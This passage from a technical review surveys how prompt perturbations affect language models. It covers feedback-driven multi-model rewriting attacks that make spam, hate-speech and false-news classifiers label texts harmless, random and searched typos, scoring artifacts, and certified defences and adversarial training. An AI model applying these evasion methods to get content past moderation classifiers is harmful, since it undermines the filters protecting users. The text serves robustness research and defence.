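All the closed models date from 2025. Sharma and colleagues describe the models they chose as smaller and non-reasoning, and leave large reasoning models for later work. So neither this experiment nor the original one with SECA shows how often a rewording would mislead a large model that reasons at length before answering.

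### Cooperating models and a similarity score

A less strict check allows much higher success rates. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, divide the rewriting among several copies of one language model. One copy explains why the target gave a text its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores how similar the new version is to the original, from 1 to 10. If the target's label hasn't changed or the score is too low, the copies receive that information and try again, for up to eight rounds. The method needs only the target's label, not its probabilities.

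The tests used spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news, and the aim was to make the target classify a text as harmless or true. The attack succeeded on 47 to 97 per cent of texts with GPT-4o and on 61 to 100 per cent with Llama-3-70B. A simpler version, without the explanation and the tailored instructions, did about as well on GPT-4o for four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a set of spam text messages, it succeeded on 25 per cent of texts, compared with 52 per cent for the full attack.

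PromptAttack, which sends fixed instructions and uses no feedback, succeeded on at most 1.15 per cent of the same texts, even without its filter. Newer models may resist small, unguided changes better than GPT-3.5 did, but the task had also changed. These datasets contained severe examples, such as strongly toxic comments, and a synonym or a typo is unlikely to make them look harmless.

The similarity score had to be at least 7 when GPT-4o did the scoring and at least 6 with Llama-3-70B. The score measured degrees of similarity rather than equivalence, and rewrites with large changes still passed. One rewrite replaced the claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee with the claim that he "supported" it, which could be true even if the original was false. A short message about an "important customer service announcement" became one about a monthly subscription,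 with a start date the original didn't mention.

Sultana and colleagues accept changes of that kind if the message still serves the sender's purpose, which is a sensible rule for testing a spam filter. Their results for hate speech and toxic comments are harder to defend. They instructed the rewriting model to remove offensive language, and they acknowledge that many of the new texts were less aggressive. A classifier that no longer labels such a text as hateful may be right. The 97 per cent success rate on hate speech is therefore weak evidence of how often rewording alone misleads GPT-4o.

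Changing the pass mark didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o, raising the mark from 5 to 7 lowered the success rate on two datasets and slightly raised it on two others. Llama-3-70B never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, and it sometimes gave high scores to short fragments of the original.

The version of PAIR that Sharma and colleagues used is the closest comparison. It also uses a judge's comments to improve its rewrites, but it heavily penalises any question that isn't equivalent to the original. Its success rate on closed models was 12 to 50 per cent. The stricter rule can't explain the whole gap in success rates, because the tasks and models also differ, but the examples above suggest that it explains much of it.

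## How much do small changes harm current models?

Most errors in real prompts come from careless typing, not from an attacker searching for changes that make the model fail, and a model that an attacker can mislead may still handle ordinary typos well. Researchers have tested both kinds of change and found losses ranging from almost none to most of a model's accuracy, partly because they made and scored the changes in different ways.

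### PromptRobust, 2023

Zhu and colleagues built *PromptRobust* to test how models handle errors in the instruction when the questions are intact. They covered 13 datasets, from film reviews to translation and mathematics, with 12 instructions for each. Some instructions described the task and others gave the model a role, with or without three worked examples. Applying seven attacks to each instruction for five models would give 5,460 perturbed instructions. The final count is 4,788, because they excluded the 672 for Vicuna and Llama 2 on four datasets where those two models gave meaningless output.

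The main measure is the performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (score with the perturbed instruction) / (score with the original instruction)

If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drop rate is 0.25. A negative rate means that the perturbation helped.

| Attack | Change to the instruction | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | words replaced using a masked language model | 0.33 |
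| TextFooler | words replaced with synonyms | 0.31 |
| Semantic | instruction written in another language, then translated into English | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | misspellings | 0.21 |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 0.17 |
| CheckList | random letters and digits added at the end | 0.12 |
| StressTest | a phrase such as "and true is true" added at the end | 0.11 |

The paper's introduction gives the average drop for word-level attacks as 39 per cent, but its own table shows 31 and 33 per cent.

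The averages also combine results from very different models. The drop rate was 0.69 for Vicuna-13B, 0.51 for Llama-2-13B, 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for GPT-4. On film reviews with two possible labels, Vicuna's rate was 0.83, so its average accuracy after an attack was at most 17 per cent, while guessing would get about half right. Vicuna probably often gave no label that the scoring software could recognise, and the paper's examples mark some replies as unavailable.

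GPT-4's low rate is also hard to interpret because its perturbed instructions came from a search on ChatGPT, and such instructions lose much of their effect on another model. Those that BERT-Attack found on ChatGPT had an average drop rate of only 0.05 on Flan-T5-large and 0.08 on UL2. Instructions found by searching on GPT-4 itself might have lowered its performance more.

### GPT-5.4 with one word in ten mistyped

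In August 2026, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models with random typos. (The first author is Jiaqian Zhu, while Kaijie Zhu led *PromptRobust*.) They picked 10 per cent of the words in each prompt and either replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. The four tests were yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), physical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). These are the average accuracies:

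| Model | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Filler words such as "um" did little harm to the open models. On the mathematics problems, filler words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5 to 84.0 per cent, while swapped letters lowered it to 56.9 per cent.

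Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the damage worse. The evidence is thin, because the GPT models answered only 100 questions per dataset. With 400 questions in total, the difference between the drops with and without extended reasoning has a margin of error of very roughly 6 percentage points, and the observed difference for neighbouring-key errors is 5.5. On PIQA the pattern reversed: the loss was 16 points without extended reasoning and 8 with it. The drops are too large to be chance, and nothing in the results suggests that reasoning protected the model.

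Some of the typos changed the question, for example by turning 24 into 42. Among mathematics problems that the open models had solved, swapped letters or digits led to a wrong answer in 77 per cent of cases when they affected a number and 33 per cent when they did not. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues regard a mistyped number as damage that no software can repair, since 42 looks as valid as 24. But changing the number also changes the correct answer, so the mathematics results overstate the models' weakness, although the 33 per cent error rate shows that typos in ordinary words also did real harm.

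### Do typos divert the model's attention?

Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from typos to the model's attention layers. In each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from other tokens. The weights in this mixture add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less for the rest. In their account, a mistyped word is split into rare tokens, which receive more than their share of the weight. In one mathematics problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the tokens from mistyped words received 67 per cent of the attention in the layers examined. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 4 instead of 14.

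To test this explanation, they recorded the attention scores from each original prompt, then reran the mistyped prompt with one of three repairs: using the recorded attention scores, replacing the embeddings of the damaged tokens with the original ones (to restore the content), or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered on 100 mathematics problems per model with swapped letters. A negative figure means the repair lowered accuracy further.

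| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to typos | 34 points | 24 points | 22 points | 14 points |
| Attention restored | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content restored | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both restored | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone hurt all four models, and the harm was statistically significant in three. This is probably because attending to the right position doesn't help if the token there is wrong. Restoring both recovered about half or more of the loss in three models, which is not very surprising because it comes close to giving the model the original prompt. For Qwen, the confidence interval runs from −300 to +18 per cent, so we can conclude very little from its result.

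Other results in the same paper suggest that the harm depends much more on which words the typos damage than on how much attention those words divert. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos diverted less attention in mathematics problems than in BoolQ but reduced accuracy far more. Once the analysis took into account whether a typo had hit a number, diverted attention no longer helped to predict errors. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues also tested problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, while typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, although both diverted attention.

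The harm also depends on which fragments a typo produces. Llama-3.3-70B scored 95 per cent on a set of mathematics problems without typos. Swapping letters lowered its score to 79 per cent. Errors typical of text-scanning software lowered it only to 91 per cent, although they broke up more words. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen the scanning fragments before.

The exact size of the harm is uncertain, because the paper's experiments disagree with each other. All the rows below are for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K problems with 10 per cent of words mistyped using neighbouring keys:

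| Experiment | Problems | Original | Mistyped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 18 points |
| Control for prompt length | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 5 points |
| Replacement of embeddings | 100 | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Repair of the text | 100 | 81% | 65% | 16 points |

The paper used different questions and prompts in some of its experiments, which may explain part of the variation. But the first two rows start from almost the same accuracy, and chance can't easily explain the 12-point gap between the mistyped results. The gap is wider for swapped letters, where the results were 42.0 per cent in the main comparison and 68.2 per cent in the control.

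The control was meant to show that typos lower accuracy by breaking up words, not by lengthening the prompt. It replaced the typos with neutral padding that added the same number of tokens. Accuracy with padding was 66.2 per cent, which falls between the results for neighbouring-key typos and swapped letters, so the control supports the claim only weakly.

### Typos in twelve languages and in legal questions

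Random typos do less harm when they don't alter numbers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, leaving all numbers intact, whether written as digits or as words. Their software imitates typing on each language's keyboard. It is more likely to alter long words, and it swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with fewer than 5 for typos that ignored the keyboard.

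The instruction-tuned models lost 3.7 to 9.9 per cent of their original scores, averaged over tasks and languages, when prompts had one typo for every ten words. The open models in the study by Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues lost 15 to 21 per cent of theirs with neighbouring-key errors. The tasks and models differ, but keeping typos out of numbers probably accounts for some of the gap.

Size helped in two of the three model families. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent and the largest 3.7 per cent, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent. The effect also depended on the language:

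| Model family | English | German | Russian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.0% | 1.5% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 17.5% |
| OLMo | 3.0% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 5.9% |

The figures are relative losses, so Gemma did slightly better in English with typos than without. OLMo scored only 20.3 on the original Bengali text, which left its score little room to fall, so its small loss there does not show that it is robust.

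The kind of typo can matter as much as the number. Zhao and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems with a typo rate of 40 per cent. The model scored 42.7 with keyboard-like typos, 36.2 with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0 with random edits that ignored the keyboard. Keyboard-like errors may be easier for the model to handle because its training data contains many of them.

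In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (June 2026), Lou and Shin asked whether models that do well on law exams would also help people who have no lawyer. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini on 100 multiple-choice questions from the LEXam collection, inserting a typo every two, three or four words. Accuracy generally fell for all three models and their ranking changed, though more typos didn't always mean lower accuracy. Lou and Shin are right to draw no firm conclusions, because a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

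Their prompts also contain more typos than most people would make. The example they print supposedly has one typo every four words, but 14 of its first 32 words contain one. Some of the typos produce other real words. For example, "on demand" becomes "no demand", a change that could alter the correct answer to a legal question.

### Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and the effect of scale

*Brittlebench* covers more kinds of change and checks whether they preserve meaning. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model judge samples of the altered questions, and three people labelled questions with the riskiest changes. The researchers report that 99.8 per cent of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The table shows the largest fall in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

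| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst change on each benchmark, so a typical change does less harm. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the exam questions of MMLU by about 2 per cent. Its average loss from three word-level changes was 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step and 2.8 points when it did not. Together with the results for GPT-5.4, this suggests that reasoning protects against typos only slightly, if at all.

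*Brittlebench* also asks how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If the model answers a share pi of the versions of question i correctly, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of pi across questions + average of pi × (1 − pi)

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in whether answers were correct for most of the open models, and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. For a model that gets half its answers right, this share is zero if it always succeeds on the same half of the questions, and 100 per cent if it succeeds on half the versions of every question. The share doesn't measure the amount of harm, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time can have a share near 100 per cent if its few errors are spread over many questions. Each model also ran only once per prompt, so the share includes random variation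 in its answers as well as the effect of wording.

Better models are not clearly more robust. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that robustness comes with competence at a task and that different kinds of perturbation act as largely interchangeable noise. The results for the larger Gemma models fit the first claim. GPT-5.4 fits it less well, since it lost slightly more accuracy than GPT-4o to neighbouring-key errors despite starting with higher accuracy. The second claim conflicts with the large difference between the effects of filler words and typos. Hard questions can hide the effect of perturbations. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos steadily lowered the accuracy of small open models on MMLU but had no clear effect on the much harder GPQA, perhaps because a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose.

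GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these experiments, so the figures may not hold for its successors.

### Is some of the harm a scoring error?

A model may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't accept. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They wrote 12 versions of each benchmark's instructions, varying the wording and the answer format, and tested seven models. They scored the results in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options or extracted an answer by fixed rules. The flexible method used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

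On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent with rigid scoring, depending on the instructions. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range is probably 1.7 points.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

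Good scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the scoring software recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were similar to the judge's. The dispute is therefore only about crude automatic scoring.

The finding weakens *PromptRobust* the most, because a perturbed instruction can easily affect the form of the answer, which seems to have happened with Vicuna. Random-typo studies may have a milder version of the problem. Mistral-7B scored 45 per cent on PIQA when 30 per cent of words had neighbouring-key errors. Guessing would score 50 per cent, since each question has two options, so some of the model's replies may not have been recognisable answers.

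Hua and colleagues didn't test typos, changes to the questions or prompts found by a search, so their result can't explain away the harm from those. Their human check also shows that individual answers can change while average accuracy hardly moves, because gains and losses can cancel out. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 instructions. On 27 per cent of the questions, and 48 per cent of those from GPQA, the answer was right under some instructions and wrong under others. Someone searching for a prompt that makes the model fail could exploit this even when the average is stable, because they need only one wording that gives a wrong answer.

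### Random errors and the worst case

The studies by Jiaqian Zhu, Zhao, and Lou and Shin all use random errors, so they can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what they measured. Let fail(x) be 1 if the model gets the perturbed prompt x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For any constraint set,

average of fail(x) over the set ≤ maximum of fail(x) over the set

Random testing estimates the average failure rate, while an adversarial search tries to find the worst-case rate. The two can be equal or far apart. Suppose random typos make a model fail 10 per cent of the time. If the model fails on the same tenth of the questions whatever the typo, the worst-case rate is also 10 per cent. But if one in ten of the possible typos makes it fail on any given question, the worst-case rate is 100 per cent.

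Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, measured the gap on older models. Their search uses gradients to find influential words and samples possible typos for them. It keeps the typo that makes a refusal to answer most likely, then repeats the process. This table shows average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks with four typos per question:

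| Model | Original | Random typos | Searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Mistral-7B lost 11.9 points with typos chosen by the search, compared with 2.6 with random typos. For Gemma-7B, the paper reports a loss of 6.3 points, but its averages give 8.3. The typos used on Vicuna-33B were found by searching on Mistral-7B, yet they still did far more harm than random ones. The comparison by Chan and colleagues, described earlier, gave a similar result.

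GPT-4 lost much less. Gan and colleagues gave it 100 questions from each dataset, with typos chosen by a search on another model. With eight typos, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 88 to 81 per cent. They take the small average losses as a sign that GPT-4 understands misspelt text about as well as people do. But they didn't run the search on GPT-4, which might have found worse typos. The typo results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 may also understate the possible harm, since neither study searched for the most harmful typo in each question.

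## Can a model be guaranteed or trained to withstand these changes?

A search that finds no harmful change shows only that the prompts it tried were harmless. A 100-character prompt has about 184 million strings two edits away, so a search that tests 10,000 of them covers less than 0.01 per cent, and a better search may succeed later. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right and for which such a proof succeeds. Attacks and certificates limit the true figure from opposite sides:

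certified accuracy ≤ accuracy on the worst allowed prompts ≤ accuracy under attack

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, report accuracy under attack, true worst-case accuracy and certified accuracy for a small classifier that sorts AG-News items into four topics. Its accuracy on unaltered items was 74.80 per cent. The Charmer attack, allowed to edit one character, reduced this to 62.20 per cent. Testing every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 texts per item, gave a true figure of 62.07 per cent, so the attack had missed very few of the items that could be made to fail. The certificate guaranteed correct answers on only 38.80 per cent of items. With two edits there were too many texts to test, and the true figure lies between 13.93 per cent (certified) and 46.47 per cent (under attack).

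### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bounds avoid testing every combination of changes by tracking ranges instead of single values. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues applied them to synonym substitutions, and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues to letters mistyped as neighbouring keys. For each word, the software lists the allowed replacements and records the lowest and highest values in each dimension of their embeddings. These ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of all the replacements.

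Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.1) and (1.2, 0.4). The first number lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.4. If the right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by 2 × first − 3 × second, the smallest possible difference over these ranges is 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.4. This is above zero, so neither synonym can change the label.

A layer with many weights works the same way. To find its lowest output, the software multiplies positive weights by the lowest inputs and negative weights by the highest. Passing these ranges through the network once covers every combination of replacements. For example, ten words with ten synonyms each would produce 26 billion texts, all covered in a single pass.

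The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, such as the corner (0.8, 0.4). If the lead were 2 × first − 5 × second, the three real words would give 2, 1.1 and 0.4, all positive, so the label would be safe. But the corner would give −0.4, so the proof would fail. The bounds get looser with each layer, so a model usually needs special training before interval bounds can certify much.

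The method suits short lists of replacements. If any character may replace any other, the box is the same at every position and contains every text of that length. Insertions and deletions are also a problem because they change the number of positions. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided the first problem by running the early layers on each altered text separately and building the box afterwards. With replacements limited to neighbouring keys on the keyboard, this meant at most 722 texts per news item. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended the method to all single-character edits, it took slightly longer than testing every altered text and certified 29.10 per cent of the news items. It did much better on one film-review classifier, certifying 33.94 per cent when the true figure was 39.68 per cent.

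### Limiting the effect of each edit

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in January 2025, bounds how far one edit can move the output. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. The software computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, for which

|g(x) − g(x0)| ≤ G × d(x, x0)

where d is the edit distance in characters. If the lead is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.5, while three might reverse it. One run of the model gives the lead, and dividing it by G gives the number of edits that the model can withstand.

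G is a product with one factor per layer. The embedding layer's factor is the largest change a single edit can cause, which is the length of the longest embedding for an insertion or deletion, or the largest distance between two embeddings for a substitution. Each later factor is an upper bound on how much its layer can magnify a difference.

The product tends to be far too large. Film-review classifiers trained in the ordinary way were 86 to 89 per cent accurate, but their values of G were between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured length, and none of their predictions could be certified. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This reduced accuracy to between 63 and 67 per cent. Always giving the more common label would score about 56 per cent.

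On news items, LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, while exhaustive testing took 29 seconds. Its best results were on long fake-news articles, where it certified 75 per cent against two edits and 79 per cent withstood the attack, though that test used only 50 articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

All these classifiers read single characters and had one convolutional layer. The method is hard to extend to current language models because a tokenizer can turn one wrong letter into several new tokens, and a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

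### Deleting words and taking a vote

A third approach needs no access to the classifier's internals. The software makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy independently with probability p_del, and runs the classifier on what remains. It then returns the label the classifier chose most often. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended this method from malware detection to text classification with any number of labels.

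Let p be the winning label's share of the vote, and suppose an attacker substitutes r words. Delete the same positions from the original and the altered text. With probability p_del^r, the deletions remove all r altered words. The two remaining texts are then identical, so the classifier gives them the same label. The votes can differ only in the other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − p_del^r. Even if all of those votes turned against the winner, its share would be at least

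p − (1 − p_del^r)

With two labels, the winner stays the same as long as this is above one half. For p = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9:

| Substitutions | Chance that all are deleted | Largest possible fall | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.271 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.481 |

The classifier is therefore guaranteed to withstand any five substitutions, but not six. With more than two labels, the second most likely label may gain the probability that the most likely one loses, so the gap between them must exceed 2 × (1 − p_del^r).

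Insertions and deletions do less damage than substitutions. If the attacker inserts r words, the random deletions remove them all with probability 0.9^r, leaving an ordinary sample from the original. The winner's share is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.9^r, which stays above one half for up to six insertions. If the attacker deletes r words, sampling from the shortened text is like sampling from the original and keeping only the samples that lack those r words. The share of wrong votes can rise from 0.05 to at most 0.05 / 0.9^r, which stays below one half for up to 21 deletions. Huang and colleagues prove that the limit for substitutions also holds for any mixture of edits, so up to five edits of any kind are safe.

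Nobody can run every possible deletion, so the software estimates p from a sample. If 3,800 of 4,000 sampled copies produce the winning answer, a cautious lower limit for p is about 0.943. The guarantee still covers five edits, but with 95 per cent confidence instead of certainty.

These results are for the language model RoBERTa. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a whole word, so any misspelling of a word counts as one edit.

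| Texts | Average words | Share deleted | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

At a deletion rate of 90 per cent, even a unanimous vote can certify no more than six edits, because 0.9^7 is below one half. The results for spam and unreliable news already reach this limit, so only a higher deletion rate could raise them.

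### The price of a larger guarantee

Deleting more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the classifier less to read. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the deletion rate depend on length, since a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be recognisable. For film reviews, one setting keeps about 23 words on average. It deletes 90 per cent of a 230-word review and almost 98 per cent of a 1,000-word review, and it never goes below 90 per cent for short ones. Changing the minimum rate shows the trade-off:

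| Minimum deletion rate | Accuracy on unaltered film reviews | Average certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.6% | 0.34 |
| 70% | 91.3% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| 95% | 85.3% | 4.26 |

On spam, a version that tunes the rate for each range of lengths certified an average of 12.35 edits, compared with 5.03 for CERT-ED, and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The method works much less well for finer distinctions. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, it certified an average of one edit, and accuracy fell from 69 to 57 per cent.

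Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the model, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the vote. This takes about two to five seconds per text on a data-centre chip for RoBERTa, but that model is tiny by current standards. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly. A model that writes a paragraph seldom produces the same one twice, so no answer would get a large share of the vote.

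A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct answer does too. Changing "24 = 2p" to "24 = 3p" takes one edit and changes the correct answer from 12 to 8, but a model with a certificate for one edit would have to answer 12 to both. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the large loss on film reviews, where one word such as "not" can reverse the opinion. Edit certificates suit spam detection better because changing a few words rarely turns an advertisement into a genuine message.

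### A certificate for ChatGPT?

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to a large language model, ChatGPT-3.5, through its public interface. A language model first ranks the words of the prompt by importance, and the software keeps only the most important ones. It then hides random words and replaces them with synonyms from a dictionary, producing 1,000 variants. An embedding model groups the variants by meaning, and only those in the largest group take part in the vote.

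The certificate has the same form as the one for deletion. If the software keeps s of n words, the chance that all d altered words are hidden is C(n−d, s) / C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The vote share can then change by at most

γ × (1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s))

where γ is the highest possible chance that the model's answer changes when an altered word remains visible. The average number of certified substitutions was 1.58 for film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

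These figures are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The safe value for γ is 1, but Wang and colleagues use the winner's vote share on the original prompt, which is valid only under an independence assumption that they don't test. The proof also relies on the original and altered prompts becoming identical once the altered words are hidden, but they can still differ if the software then fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. The proof applies to votes before they are grouped by meaning, so an altered prompt might still have a different largest group. Finally, the result covers changes to the shortened prompt, but a user changes the full one, which may affect which words the first step keeps.

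The formula also allows any new words, so a certificate for one substitution in a mathematics problem would cover replacing a number, even though that changes the correct answer.

### Why "same meaning" is hard to certify

Users would want a guarantee that covers every prompt with the same meaning as the original. A proof would have to cover all of those prompts, so it needs an exact definition of which prompts count, and no such definition exists. A language model can judge whether a single prompt keeps the original meaning, but nobody can list every prompt it would accept, and it wrongly accepts some.

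A limit on edit distance is exact, but it allows some edits that change a question's meaning and excludes many paraphrases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for attacks that preserve meaning. A certificate covering paraphrases therefore needs a formal substitute for meaning, such as a fixed list of synonyms for each word or a set of grammatical rules for rewriting. If these allow only a few rewrites, testing the model on all of them is enough for a proof.

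Random testing can support a weaker claim than a guarantee. If a model failed on 1 per cent of the rewrites that some generator produces, it would pass all of 300 independent tests only about 5 per cent of the time. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent for that generator. It is not evidence about the worst rewrite, or about rewrites from another source.

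### Training against the worst prompt

Adversarial training tries to make the model more robust instead of measuring how robust it is. With θ for the model's weights, the problem is

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of −log P(y | x) over all x with d(x, x0) ≤ ε ]

The average is over the training examples. The inner part is the search that most of the earlier sections describe, and the outer part is ordinary training on the prompts that search finds. The two alternate because each update to the weights may change which prompt is worst.

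Searching real text is slow. At 200 queries per text, one of the limits mentioned earlier, preparing 100,000 training texts could take 20 million queries. The search also finds only some of the harmful prompts, so the model learns to resist the attack used in training. Huang and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which adversarially trained models did well against that attack and less well against others.

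Searching in embedding space is much faster. The software adds a small list of numbers δ to the embeddings, moves δ in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks δ whenever its size exceeds the limit. This takes a few gradient steps instead of hundreds of queries, and the altered embeddings don't have to match real tokens.

Because of that freedom, the changes used in training don't match the attacks that people can carry out. The invented tokens in the section on gradients were at (1, 0), (1.2, −0.2) and (0, −1). With a limit of 0.2 around the first, the model trains only on shifted points that no text can produce, because the nearest other token is 0.28 away. A limit of 1.5 includes all three tokens, but also a large region between and around them, and the model may lose accuracy by learning to give one answer throughout that region. The embeddings of synonyms can also be far apart,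 as Lei and colleagues noted, and a typo often replaces one token with several, which no shift of a single embedding can imitate.

Huang and colleagues tested FreeLB, an embedding-space method that Chen Zhu and colleagues published in 2020, against five attacks on real text. The table shows accuracy on 200 film reviews after each attack. Before the attacks, FreeLB's accuracy was 94 per cent and CERT-ED's was 86 to 89 per cent.

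| Attack | Type of change | FreeLB | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | word replacements | 6.0% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | synonyms | 10.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 48.5% | 54.0% |
| BAE-I | inserted words | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| CLARE | mixed edits | 73.5% | 67.5% |

FreeLB was more accurate than CERT-ED on unaltered reviews and did slightly better against insertions, but it gave almost no protection against word replacements. Its 6 per cent accuracy against replacements is below the 11.4 per cent that Li and colleagues measured for an undefended BERT classifier, although the models and attack settings differ. Part of CERT-ED's advantage may come from its random votes, which make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change has helped.

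### Correcting the average shift

A defence against ordinary typing errors doesn't need to handle the worst case. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues reported in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (May 2026) that random changes to a prompt often shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction. Their method, debiasing, estimates the average shift and subtracts it.

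Suppose a model answers "yes" if a score is above zero, and two clean prompts score 1 and −1. If typos lower every score by 1.2 on average, the first prompt falls to −0.2 and the answer becomes wrong. Adding 1.2 back restores both answers. The same correction raises the scores of the clean prompts to 2.2 and 0.2, however, and the second is now wrong. To reduce this side effect, Zhou and colleagues let the correction depend on the prompt:

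corrected score = score − (w · features of the prompt + β)

A form of linear regression on pairs of clean and altered prompts gives w and β. This method requires access to the model's weights, but no correct answers or retraining.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 random variants of each. Format changes altered the prompt's layout. Text changes included typos, look-alike characters and markup. They selected tasks on which each model did well on clean prompts and lost accuracy on altered ones. Accuracy is averaged over the labels, and losses are relative to accuracy on clean prompts.

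| Model and change | Accuracy lost to the changes | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
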